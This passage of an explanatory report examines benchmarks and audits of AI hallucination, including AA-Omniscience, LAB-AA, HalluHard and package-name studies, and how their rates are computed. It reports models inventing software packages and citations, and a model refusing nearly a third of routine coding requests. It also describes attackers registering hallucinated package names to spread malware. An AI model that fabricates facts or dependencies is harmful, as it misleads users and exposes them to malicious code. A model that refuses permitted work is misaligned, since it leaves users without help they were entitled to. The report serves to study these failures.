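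AA-Omniscience, built by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, covers fields closer to professional work. For the first version, a program drew questions from authoritative publications on 42 topics, including law, health and software, then revised or discarded those that were ambiguous or relied on the wording of one source (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). The questions are meant for experts, and the model works without search or documents. It is instructed to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. Few users add such an instruction, so a model may guess more often in ordinary use.

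A grading model then sorts the replies into four groups. One question asks for the energy content of coke made from coal, in million British thermal units per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a statement of uncertainty counts as not attempted.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026, has 3,000 questions and uses OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the grader. On 1 November 2026, it listed a different leader for each of its three measures. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, at 54. The net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly.

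### One set of answers, several rates

Artificial Analysis calculates the hallucination rate as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The formula leaves out correct answers, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, not how often it is wrong across all questions.

The table applies this formula and three others to the approximate results of two models on 100 questions.

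| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68 | 48 |
| Wrong | 22 | 2 |
| Partial answer or none | 10 | 50 |
| Wrong-answer share: wrong out of all questions | 22% | 2% |
| Hallucination rate: wrong out of all that are not right | 69% | 4% |
| Wrong out of right and wrong together | 24% | 4% |
| Net score: right minus wrong | 46 | 46 |

Because of rounding, the hallucination rate for Fable 5.1 comes out slightly below the published 70%. The model gets about two questions in ten wrong, but someone who sees "70%" may conclude that it gets seven in ten wrong. Even specialist publications make this mistake. *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns From Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks* describes the rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, then reports that Gemini 3 Pro had an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. If both were shares of all answers, they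 would add up to 142%. The 88% is a share of the 46 questions in every 100 that the model did not get right, which works out to about 40 wrong answers.

The rate can also rise when a model improves. If Fable 5.1 learned the answers to five of the ten questions it now leaves open, it would get 73 right and still get 22 wrong. Its hallucination rate would rise from 69% to 81%, because the 22 wrong answers would be divided by the 27 questions it didn't answer correctly, instead of 32.

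Conversely, a model can easily achieve a low rate without knowing much, since one that never answers has a rate of zero. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, as having the lowest rate on the older version of the test, at 1%. Much larger models had the best net scores. In the 2025 results from Jackson and colleagues, Claude 4.5 Haiku had one of the lowest hallucination rates, 26%, and an accuracy of 16%. Those figures imply that it got about 22% of all questions wrong, more than it got right.

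Net scores have the opposite problem, since they can hide a large difference in behaviour. Fable 5.1 and Argon tie only because the net score adds one point for a right answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer. With the three-point penalty from the earlier discussion of guessing, Fable 5.1 would score 2 and Argon 42. With no penalty, Fable 5.1 would win 68 to 48. The F1 formula from SimpleQA Verified also favours Fable 5.1, roughly 72 to 64.

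Which model is better depends on how the answers are used. Someone who relies on every answer without checking it needs to know the share of definite answers that are wrong, which is 24% for Fable 5.1 and 4% for Argon. At the 5% break-even rate from the earlier $500 example, checking answers to questions this hard would save money with Fable 5.1 but not with Argon. However, Argon's user would still have to find about half of the answers elsewhere.

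### Summaries and mixed suites

Tests of unfaithful output check a model's response against a source it was given. The software company Vectara asks each model to summarise a passage using only the facts in it, then uses a classifier it trained for this task to judge whether the passage supports the summary. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries judged unsupported. It does not reflect how many details a summary invents or how serious the errors are.

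Vectara tested models on about a thousand short documents until November 2025, when it switched to more than 7,700 articles, many much longer, from fields such as law, medicine and finance. The best models had hallucination rates below 1% on the old set. On the new one, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model, had a rate of 3.3% in late 2025, while the far more capable Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6%. So the models that know the most facts are not always the most faithful summarisers, and a good score on SimpleQA Verified is weak evidence that a model will summarise a contract accurately.

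Google DeepMind launched its FACTS suite with the data-science platform Kaggle in December 2025. Its four tests cover recalling facts from memory, answering with the help of web search, answering questions about images, and writing long answers based on a supplied document. Other models grade the answers. In the document test, a reply must address the request as well as stay within the source, so a model cannot score well with a safe but useless sentence.

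The overall FACTS score is the average accuracy across the four tests. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score at launch, 68.8%. The remaining 31% includes abstentions and replies that failed to address the request, so it is not a hallucination rate. The average also obscures the result on the test most relevant to a given user. A firm that only summarises its own documents, for example, has little use for a score based three-quarters on memory, search and images.

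### Legal documents checked for material hallucinations

Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to lawyers, built a benchmark from the kind of work junior lawyers do. Its task instructions average about fifty words. Harvey says the files mix important and peripheral documents, and the issues are spread across several of them. In one task, the agent has to find the clauses in a company's contracts that a takeover would trigger.

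Artificial Analysis runs its own version, LAB-AA, on 120 private tasks from 24 areas of legal practice. The agent reads the case documents and writes memos, deposition summaries, marked-up contracts and similar work. Three models from different developers grade each document the agent writes against 44 to 90 pass-or-fail criteria.

In version 1.1, a separate check looks for hallucinations in two stages. According to Artificial Analysis, a "lister" model lists possible false assertions and quotes the evidence. A "skeptic" model then compares each one with the case documents and upholds it, dismisses it or merges it with another. The check covers statements that contradict the documents, content attributed to documents that do not contain it, and specific claims about the case that have no basis in the record. A hallucination is "material" if it would mislead a reader on a substantive point.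 One material hallucination reduces the task's score to zero.

The table gives results from Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* on 3 December 2026, with each model at its highest setting.

| Model | Criteria passed | Tasks with every criterion passed and no material hallucination | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 (OpenAI) | 94.4% | 20.8% | 0.03 |
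| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 93.8% | 15.0% | 0.06 |
| Muse Wonder Full (Meta) | 95.5% | 13.1% | 0.62 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 96.0% | 8.9% | 1.68 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 91.0% | 7.2% | 0.75 |

The third column averages the three graders' verdicts. Muse Spark 1.3 passed more criteria than any other of the fifteen leading models, but it also had the most material hallucinations. Its documents contained an average of more than one seriously misleading statement each, yet a partner who judged them by how thoroughly they covered the issues would rate them highly.

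The last column comes closer to p than any other benchmark figure in this section, because it counts only errors that matter, in whole pieces of work. But it gives the average number of errors per document, not the share of documents with an error. About 81% of Muse Spark 1.3's documents would contain at least one hallucination if the hallucinations were scattered at random, but the share would be much lower if they were concentrated in a few documents.

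Astra for Law averaged 0.03 material hallucinations per task, or about one in every 33 documents. Suppose a lawyer's check of one document costs $500 and catches 80% of such errors. The check pays for itself if an uncaught error would cost more than about $21,000, which is more likely in a takeover than in a dispute over a deposit. Hallucinations are also only one reason to review the work, since about four-fifths of the best model's documents missed at least one criterion or contained a material hallucination.

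The 0.03 figure comes from only three or four hallucinations in 120 tasks. If errors occur at random, a count of four is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.09 per task, so the difference between 0.03 and 0.06 in the table may be due to chance. Artificial Analysis also designed the second stage to be conservative about what it upholds, which probably lowers the count.

Artificial Analysis chose GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to run the hallucination check after comparing alternatives. Among the fifteen leading entries, the OpenAI models have 0.03 to 0.09 material hallucinations per task, while the others all have at least 0.36. OpenAI's models may hallucinate less, but a checker may also overlook the kinds of error that related models make. Artificial Analysis reports that its three graders show minimal bias towards their own developers' models, but that finding applies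 to the criteria, for which it averages the three graders' verdicts, not to the hallucination check.

Finally, the check leaves out citations to case law and statutes, so a memo could cite a court ruling that doesn't exist and still be scored as having no material hallucinations.

### From statements to documents

Length explains much of the difference between a reassuring rate and a worrying one. Let q be the chance that a single statement is false. If errors are independent, the chance that a text of n statements contains at least one is

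1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If 1% of statements are false, a text of 50 statements has about a 40% chance of containing an error.

| False statements | Text of 10 statements | Text of 50 statements | Text of 200 statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | Almost 100% |

The clinical notes described earlier had a significant hallucination in roughly 0.65% of their sentences. By the same formula, a note of 50 sentences would have a 28% chance of containing one, so the same notes could be reported as having a rate of 0.65% per sentence or 28% per note.

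The formula also shows how reliable individual statements must be before a long document can go unchecked. The break-even rate for the $5,000 task was 0.5% per output. A document of 50 statements falls below that rate only if fewer than one statement in 10,000 contains a material error. Checking 50 statements usually costs more than checking one, which raises the break-even rate, but it costs less than 50 times as much if a reader can check related statements against the same page.

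Errors in real documents are unlikely to be independent. A model that misreads the date of a contract may then get the notice period and renewal date wrong. If 1,000 documents of 50 statements each contained 500 false statements in total, independent errors would affect about 395 documents, but errors in groups of five, with one group per document, would affect only 100.

The LAB-AA results suggest that failures cluster. Astra for Law passed 94.4% of the criteria, and a typical task has 55 criteria. If each criterion were an independent trial, the model would pass all 55 about 4% of the time, but it did so in at least 20.8% of cases. Most of these failures may not be hallucinations, so we can't draw exact conclusions about false statements from this comparison. It does show that calculating from an average failure rate as if failures were independent can greatly overstate the share of documents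 with a fault. Clustering also makes selective checking more useful, if there is a way to identify the faulty documents.

### Difficult questions and imperfect graders

Benchmark designers choose difficult questions because easy ones do not separate good models from better ones. A model that answers 95 of 100 ordinary questions correctly has an error rate of 5%. If the designer drops 90 questions that every model gets right, the same model gets 5 of the remaining 10 wrong, and its error rate rises to 50%.

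Jackson and colleagues filtered their questions in this way, testing each against models from many developers to make sure the set was hard enough. Artificial Analysis reported in its launch article, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly "when given a difficult question". That qualifier can easily be left out when the finding is repeated, but it matters because an accountant who asks mostly routine questions should expect a much lower error rate than the benchmark's.

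As models improve, they also saturate a test. Nearly all of them answer nearly everything correctly, so the scores no longer distinguish between them. To prevent this, Artificial Analysis removed saturated questions from version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience. It also added questions and corrected some that were ambiguous or had errors. Most models then scored lower, which Artificial Analysis attributes to the new question set, not to any decline in the models. Anyone who compares a score from September 2026 with one from November is partly comparing two sets of questions. The same is true of comparing scores on Vectara's leaderboard from before and after November 2025.

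Even scores for the same benchmark can differ between testers. Vals AI, another testing company, runs Harvey's legal tasks with Harvey's own tools and grading method, and warns that its results are not comparable with those from LAB-AA. Scores for successive models can therefore be compared only when the questions, tools and grader stayed the same.

Nearly all of these tests use a model to grade answers, because people could not grade thousands of answers from every new model. Jackson and colleagues tried several graders and picked the one that agreed best with human grading. The choice of grader affects the result. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that scores on its general index of model ability rose slightly when it upgraded the graders in August 2026, because the grading had become more robust, although the rankings stayed largely the same.

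Grading errors matter most for the most reliable models. If the grader wrongly rejects 1% of correct answers, Fable 5.1, with 68 correct answers in 100, would have about 0.7 wrong answers added to its 22, which hardly changes its result. Argon would have about 0.5 added to its 2, making its share of wrong answers look a quarter higher than it is. Mistakes in the reference answers have the same effect. When a model's share of wrong answers is low enough, the benchmark's errors affect the result as much as the model's own errors do. This probably happens well above the 0.025% at which the check on the $100,000 task breaks even.

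Another risk is that developers may train on published questions, deliberately or not. Artificial Analysis removed the 600 questions it had released with the first version and keeps most of the new set private. When it launched version 1.1, the scores of 86 models on the public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points, which shows that the two groups were about equally hard. Developers could still train on the public questions later.

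### Tests without search

SimpleQA Verified and AA-Omniscience test models without search tools, but many people use products that search the web. Someone who asks one of these products for the energy content of coke can expect it to look up the figure, so the hallucination rate on these tests may be much higher than the rate that person encounters.

Jackson and colleagues argue that testing memory is useful because a model needs knowledge to search well. In the company's example, a user asks about "MCP", and a model that doesn't recognise the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software, searches for "Multi Client Persistence" instead. Calibration also matters, because a model that is overconfident in its answer may not search at all. A memory test can therefore help a buyer compare models that will later have search, but it can't measure how many errors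 remain once they have it. The search portion of FACTS measures this more directly, as does HalluHard, a test that includes conversations with web search.

LAB-AA has a related limit because its agents have no internet access and can use only the documents supplied. These conditions resemble a review of confidential files, but not legal research.

### Applying a benchmark to one's own work

A benchmark is most useful for choosing between models, and only if its tasks resemble the job. For a law firm that summarises contracts, the gap between 0.03 and 1.68 material hallucinations per document is large enough to matter even if both figures are somewhat wrong. A two-point difference in a net score is too small to rely on when the scores may be somewhat wrong.

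Overall rankings can also be misleading for a particular profession. In Artificial Analysis's first AA-Omniscience results, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law and software engineering, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health. Scores for narrower areas rest on very few tasks. LAB-AA has only five in each area of legal practice, so one bad document in tax law, for example, can move a model's score for that area by 20 percentage points.

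No benchmark here measures p for a particular office, because p depends on that office's questions, documents, instructions and software, and on which errors would cost it money. The office can estimate p by checking a random sample of its own outputs. If the true error rate were 0.5%, a sample of about 600 outputs would contain no errors only one time in twenty. An office that finds none in 600 can therefore be fairly confident that its rate is below 0.5%, the break-even rate for the $5,000 task. If its checkers catch only 80% of material errors, it can be equally confident only that its rate is below about 0.6%, which is slightly above the break-even rate.

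At $20 a check, such a sample costs $12,000, which the office would recover by leaving the next 600 outputs unchecked. But the result applies only to the model tested. All fifteen leading entries on the December 2026 LAB-AA list came out between September and November that year, so an office that wanted to keep up with the best models would soon need another sample.

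## How rates have changed with model size, training and web search

An office that checks a sample of its model's outputs learns the error rate of that model only. To judge whether the next model will need less checking, the office has to know why error rates change. The next model may be larger, trained to decline more questions, or able to search the web. One release often combines these changes, but they remove different errors. A model that declines more often leaves the user more questions to answer, and a model that searches the web can still misreport the page it finds.

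### Larger models and cited answers

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested three versions each of OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5, from small to large, on the same difficult questions. The benchmark has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Half of the research questions concern papers with 5 to 30 citations, and the other half papers with more than 1,000. Another model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. The model under test must cite sources for its factual claims.

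A judging program built on GPT-5-mini picks out claims, looks for the cited sources and reads their full text where it can. It counts a claim as a hallucination if the source does not exist or does not support the claim. This includes true statements with the wrong citation, so the rate is higher than the share of statements that are false. In law, research and medicine, the hallucination rate is the share of checked claims that are hallucinations. Each of these fields has 100 opening questions, and the program checks at most five claims per reply. In programming, the rate is the share of replies that use a nonexistent package, function or argument.

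Two people labelled about 120 of the research claims to test the judge. The judge agreed with them on 87.9% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim, and they agreed with each other on 92.5%. The table gives hallucination rates without web search, in percent.

| Field | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
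| Law | 77.3 | 63.5 | 52.8 | 67.1 | 51.8 | 44.8 |
| Research | 96.9 | 92.6 | 91.1 | 92.9 | 87.3 | 84.0 |
| Medicine | 95.3 | 92.7 | 92.8 | 95.7 | 86.1 | 85.6 |
| Programming | 71.0 | 54.7 | 50.3 | 62.5 | 37.2 | 25.7 |
| Average | 85.1 | 75.9 | 71.8 | 79.5 | 65.6 | 60.0 |

The larger models had lower average rates in both families, but most of the improvement came in law and programming. Between GPT-5-nano and GPT-5, the rate fell by 24.5 points in law and by only 2.5 in medicine, where GPT-5 did no better than GPT-5-mini. Fan and colleagues suspect that function names and paper titles recur across the web, while the details of a paper usually appear only in its full text. If so, a larger model has little more text from which to learn those details. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the sizes of these models, and the versions may also differ in training, so size may not explain the whole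 difference.

*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) separates two faults that a single hallucination rate combines, describing the wrong subject and getting details wrong. Models write an overview of about 200 words on a subject, such as the actor Robin Williams, and must include three details, such as his occupation, birthplace and children. A program first tests whether the reply describes the right subject and only then checks the details, counting any that are missing as wrong. A larger model might stop confusing one person with another and still get birthplaces wrong. Its hallucination rate would fall, but the remaining errors would be harder to notice, since a reader is more likely to spot a biography of the wrong person than a wrong birthplace.

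### Impossible requests and invented packages

Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, tested 17 models on 270 impossible programming requests. Some asked for something mathematically impossible, such as an exact count of the distinct items in a stream using a fixed amount of memory. Others named packages (ready-made code that programmers download from public registries) that did not exist. The models should have pointed out the problem, but they wrote ungrounded code for 54% of the requests.

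Larger models hallucinated less often, especially when a request was theoretically impossible or contradicted itself. On those requests, models with up to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) hallucinated 84% of the time, and those with at least 80 billion did so 32% of the time. On requests involving nonexistent packages and software features, the rates were 88% and 61%. The largest models still hallucinated on 85% of the requests involving JavaScript and Rust packages, and DeepSeek-V3.2, the biggest at 671 billion parameters, did so on all 22 of them.

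A model can work out by reasoning that a request contradicts a theorem, but not that nobody has published a package called "dotenv-vault-lite". For that, it needs information from its training or a search. Of the 17 models, 16 treated this invented package as real, and DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied an installation command, a list of options and a security tip. The models caught 86% of misspelled package names but accepted 94% of fictional names that were spelled correctly.

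The request explained 34% of the variance in outcomes, while the choice of model explained only 15%. This is useful for selective checking, because a firm can check every package name whichever model it uses. The 85% figure doesn't indicate everyday error rates, since few programmers ask for packages that don't exist. All 17 models were also open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and the leading commercial models may do better.

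### Errors that lead to more errors

In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) measured how the share of unsupported claims changes between the start and end of a long reply. Chakrabarti tested three families of open-weight models, including Alibaba's Qwen3, and concluded that "bigger language models are less reliable". The table gives the Qwen3 results on LongFact++, a test of long factual answers. The first two columns of figures are Chakrabarti's estimates, and the other two are calculated from them.

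| Model size (parameters) | Unsupported at the start | Relative rise by the end | Unsupported at the end | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63.0% | 13.9% | 72% | 9 |
| 1.7 billion | 38.3% | 48.5% | 57% | 19 |
| 4 billion | 26.5% | 86.6% | 49% | 23 |
| 8 billion | 21.2% | 96.6% | 42% | 20 |
| 14 billion | 18.7% | 82.1% | 34% | 15 |
| 32 billion | 11.1% | 152.8% | 28% | 17 |

The share of unsupported claims rises between the start and end of a reply, and the relative rise is about eleven times as large in the biggest model as in the smallest. But the biggest model is more accurate at the end of a reply than the smallest is at the start. Part of the difference in relative rise arises because a model that starts with a high rate has little room to get worse. On another of Chakrabarti's tests, 97% of the smallest model's claims are unsupported at the start, so its rate cannot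 rise by more than about 3%. In percentage points, the rise on LongFact++ is largest in the 4-billion-parameter model and does not keep growing with model size.

Larger models have a less consistent advantage on WildHallucinations, which asks about subjects from real conversations with chatbots. The share of the 32-billion-parameter model's claims that are unsupported rises from 45% at the start of a reply to roughly 85% at the end, not far below the smallest model's 92%. Averaged over whole replies, 37.1% of its claims are supported, compared with 42.3% for the 14-billion-parameter model.

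An error can lead to more errors because it stays in the text from which the model predicts what comes next. Chakrabarti compared claims that followed an unsupported claim with claims that followed a supported one, in replies that contained both kinds. Those that followed an unsupported claim were 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported themselves in the smallest Qwen3 model, and 1.71 times as likely in the 8-billion-parameter model. These later errors are also harder to detect from the model's uncertainty, because semantic entropy, a common measure of it, was about 30% lower for them than for the error that began the run.

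Someone who finds a false claim in a long answer should therefore check the claims after it carefully. The evidence comes from one author and from models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so it cannot show how steeply errors rise in the products most offices use.

### Declining more questions

A developer can reduce wrong answers without teaching the model any new facts. OpenAI's 2025 reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem before replying, had high error rates on PersonQA, OpenAI's test of facts about people. According to The Day After AI's blog post *ChatGPT 5.1 vs Rivals*, o3 had a hallucination rate of around 33%, and o4-mini's was higher. OpenAI did not publish PersonQA results for GPT-5, but in the SimpleQA comparison given earlier, gpt-5-thinking-mini got far fewer questions wrong than o4-mini, entirely because it abstained more often.

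Google's models changed in a similar way on AA-Omniscience. Out of every 100 questions, Gemini 3 Pro got about 40 wrong and left only 6 unanswered or partly answered. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all replies that were not fully correct. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that this rate fell 38 points with Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 88% to about 50%. If accuracy stayed the same, wrong answers fell from about 40 to 23 in 100, entirely because the model declined more often.

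Better knowledge alone could hardly have produced that fall. If Gemini 3.1 Pro had still left only 6 questions in 100 unanswered, a rate of 50% would mean that it answered only 6 wrongly and the other 88 correctly, an accuracy of 88%. The highest accuracy that Artificial Analysis lists on the newer and harder version of the test is 68%.

Gemini 4 Argon was tested on that newer version, so its accuracy of 48% can't be compared directly with Gemini 3 Pro's. But Argon also guessed much less often, and the drop is far too large for the new questions to explain. Out of every 100 questions, it gave wrong answers to about 2 of the 52 it didn't get right, where guessing at Gemini 3 Pro's rate would have produced about 46. Gemini 4 Carbon, a model of the same generation, had a hallucination rate of 11% and a net score of 54, which imply about 59 right answers and 5 wrong ones in 100. Someone using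 Carbon would therefore have fewer unanswered questions to look up than someone using Argon, but more than twice as many wrong answers to find.

Test scores now give developers some reason to make models decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* assigns 10% of the company's general index of model ability to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and another 5% to a low hallucination rate. With these weights, a model in Argon's position would raise its expected score by guessing only if it were more than 50% sure of the answer. That threshold is lower than the 75% and 90% that Kalai and colleagues tested, but the weighting is the kind of change they called for, in a score that developers care about.

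Models sometimes guess when they should decline to answer. Fan and colleagues wrote 350 short questions, some about artworks and research papers they had made up, and others about real but obscure ones, such as works shown in local galleries. Models were more likely to guess, instead of abstaining, when the work was real but obscure than when it was invented. Fan and colleagues suggest that the training text contains enough about an obscure work to prompt a guess but too little to produce a correct answer. Theory also predicts the most errors on rare facts like these.

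The result seems to conflict with the models' readiness to accept made-up packages. One likely reason is that the requests were phrased differently. Fan and colleagues asked about an item directly, while many of Dasu and colleagues' requests mentioned a package in passing, as part of a task. Dasu and colleagues found that phrasing a task as routine work instead of a question raised hallucination by 21 points. A model that declines appropriately when asked a direct question may therefore be less careful when given a task.

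### Web search

With web search, models can answer nearly all the questions on the simplest tests correctly. Fan and colleagues cite an accuracy of 95.1% on SimpleQA for GPT-5 with reasoning and web search. Without search, GPT-5 got about half of the questions right in the experiment by Kalai and colleagues. About 3% of SimpleQA's questions or answers are faulty, so scores have little room to improve.

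Search also narrows the gap in accuracy between models. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives results from Google's FACTS suite, in which Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 30.6% on questions answered from memory. On a different set of questions, answered with search, they scored 83.8% and 73.2%. Because the questions differ, the change in each model's score does not measure what search added. But the gap between the models was 46 points from memory and 11 with search, which suggests that how much a model has memorised matters less once it can look things up.

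HalluHard is a harder test of search, because the model must correctly report what its sources say. Fan and colleagues ran two models on it with and without search. The rates are again in percent.

| Field | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
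| Medicine | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search helped most in research and medicine, where size had helped least. Moving from Claude Haiku to Claude Opus lowered the hallucination rate in research by 9 points, and adding search to Opus lowered it by another 54. The rate rose slightly with search in two cases, Claude in programming and GPT-5.2 in law, but these differences are small enough to be due to chance. The models date from 2025, and Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5, so 30% is probably out of date as an estimate of the best products' current rate.

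The research questions show which errors remained. The table separates claims whose source does not exist or has wrong details from claims that the cited source does not support, though one claim can have both faults.

| Model | Faulty reference | Content not supported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% |
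| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 6.4% | 51.6% |

For Claude, faulty references fell by 82% and unsupported content by 65%, although unsupported content fell more in percentage points. For GPT-5.2, the declines were 77% and 30%. Fan and colleagues point out that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from a link. A model might therefore find the right paper but be unable to read it. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, and Claude cited more encyclopedic sources, which probably explains why Claude's claims had better support.

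Search reduced the share of hallucinations that a quick check could catch. The quickest check of a citation is to see whether the source exists. Without search, 46% of Claude's hallucinated claims (38.6 of every 84.0) had a faulty reference, so this check could have caught up to 46% of them. With search, it could have caught up to 24%. For GPT-5.2, the share fell from 37% to 12%. Search left fewer errors overall, but a larger proportion of them can be found only by reading the source, which takes longer. In the break-even formula, p fell, but so did d for the quick check.

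### Longer conversations and longer reasoning

In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose in later turns of a conversation. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn appeared again later, because the model's input for each reply includes the whole conversation, so it can build on its own mistakes. In programming, the rate fell, because conversations began with broad requests to build something and narrowed to fixing one function, which gave the model fewer chances to make things up.

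Reasoning lowered the hallucination rate of some models. GPT-5.2 hallucinated on 46.4% of its legal claims without reasoning and on 25.7% at its highest reasoning setting, although the rate rose from 28.8% at the low setting to 33.5% at the medium one. DeepSeek's reasoning model had an average rate of 76.8%, about the same as the 75.8% for the version without reasoning.

For Claude Opus 4.5, more reasoning barely changed the hallucination rate on legal questions, which was 46.2% at the lowest reasoning setting and 44.8% at the highest. But its replies contained more claims at the highest setting, so the number that Fan and colleagues checked rose from 1,184 to 1,454. The number of hallucinated claims therefore rose from about 547 to 651, and a person verifying the replies would have had more errors to find.

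Newer reasoning models are not always better either. *HalluWorld* (2026) tests models against small artificial worlds where the truth is known exactly. On the settings that proved hardest, o3 had an average hallucination rate of 15.5%, compared with 17.1% for GPT-5.5 with reasoning and 17.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. The differences are small, but there is no sign of progress on those settings since o3.

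### The same package test, two years on

Few experiments have put the same questions to models released in different years. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated an experiment by Spracklen and colleagues, who had tested 16 models released up to mid-2024. Churilov gave the same set of about 40,000 programming questions to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, then checked every package name in the replies against the public registries for Python and JavaScript.

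When a model invents a package name, an attacker can register that name and fill the package with malicious code, which a programmer who follows the model's advice will install. At least 23 of the names the models suggested had previously hosted malware, which the registries had removed. Only about 1% of the hallucinated names were registered within six months.

| Model | Hallucinated share of package mentions | Share of replies with a hallucinated package | Refusals |
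|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

The lowest hallucination rate has not improved since the 2024 cohort, in which the best model, GPT-4 Turbo, hallucinated 3.59% of the packages it mentioned, slightly less than the best model in the new cohort. Open-weight models did improve. They averaged 21.7% in the 2024 cohort, while DeepSeek V3.2, the only one that Churilov tested, was at 4.80%, close to the best models.

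The improvement may be even smaller than these figures suggest. Churilov removed some false alarms that earlier counts had included, such as correct code that uses a different name for a package than the registry does. Together with the live registry checks, this lowered every 2026 rate by about a fifth. The 2024 figures lack these corrections, so the older models' true rates were probably somewhat lower than published.

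Size did not predict the order here. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smaller of the two Anthropic models, hallucinated less than Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest share of replies with an invented package, but it refused or returned no usable code for almost a third of the questions. When it did give code, about 3.1% of its replies contained an invented package, compared with 2.4% for Haiku.

Churilov's test did not use the strongest models available even at the time, and it ran GPT-5.4-mini with minimal reasoning to limit costs. A stronger model allowed more reasoning might do better, as might a weaker one that looked up each name in the registry before recommending it. Because a lookup takes little effort, this kind of error could disappear from products even if the underlying models never improve.

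### Projecting the trends forward

Wrong answers to short questions have fallen fastest, from about 40 in 100 for Gemini 3 Pro to 2 for Gemini 4 Argon. That pace cannot continue, because Argon has almost no wrong answers left to remove by declining to answer. Its users will now benefit mainly if it can answer more of the 50 in 100 questions it declines, which requires knowledge from either more training or search. Other developers could still make the same reduction, since Claude Fable 5.1 gets 22 questions in 100 wrong.

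HalluHard found that search sharply reduced how often 2025 models misreported real sources. But comparing the same model with and without search doesn't show how the error rate changes over time, so there is no trend to extrapolate. A product that can open and read PDFs may do much better than the ones Fan and colleagues tested.

People also change what they ask models. Fan and colleagues note that without search, the GPT-5 family can hallucinate at a rate of only around 1% on LongFact, an older test about well-documented subjects. On HalluHard, the same family averaged between 65% and 85% without search. Some of that gap arises because HalluHard requires correct citations, but much of it comes from its more obscure questions. An accountant who moves from asking about routine tax rules to asking about rare exemptions could see more errors, even from a better model.

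Longer tasks have a similar effect. In the earlier example, 1% of a model's statements are false, so about 39% of its 50-statement memos contain at least one false statement if errors are independent. Suppose its successor halves the rate to 0.5%, but the firm has it write reports of 200 statements. About 63% of the reports now contain an error. To keep the share at 39%, the error rate would have had to fall to a quarter of the original, because the documents are four times as long. Both percentages would be lower if errors came in clusters, but the percentage for reports would be higher if errors became more frequent towards the end of a long text.

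## Errors found in professional work

Many lawyers, doctors and researchers read a model's answer before using it, so the errors left in their finished work depend on how often models hallucinate on the questions they ask and how often people catch the mistakes. Some of the evidence comes from lists of known mistakes. The rest comes from audits, in which reviewers check a defined set of documents or answers and report what share contain errors. Only audits give an error rate to compare with a break-even rate.

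### Fabricated cases in court filings

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions about AI hallucinations. It held 2,334 cases from dozens of countries in late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin includes a decision if the court found or implied that someone had relied on material a model made up, and he also includes some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed.

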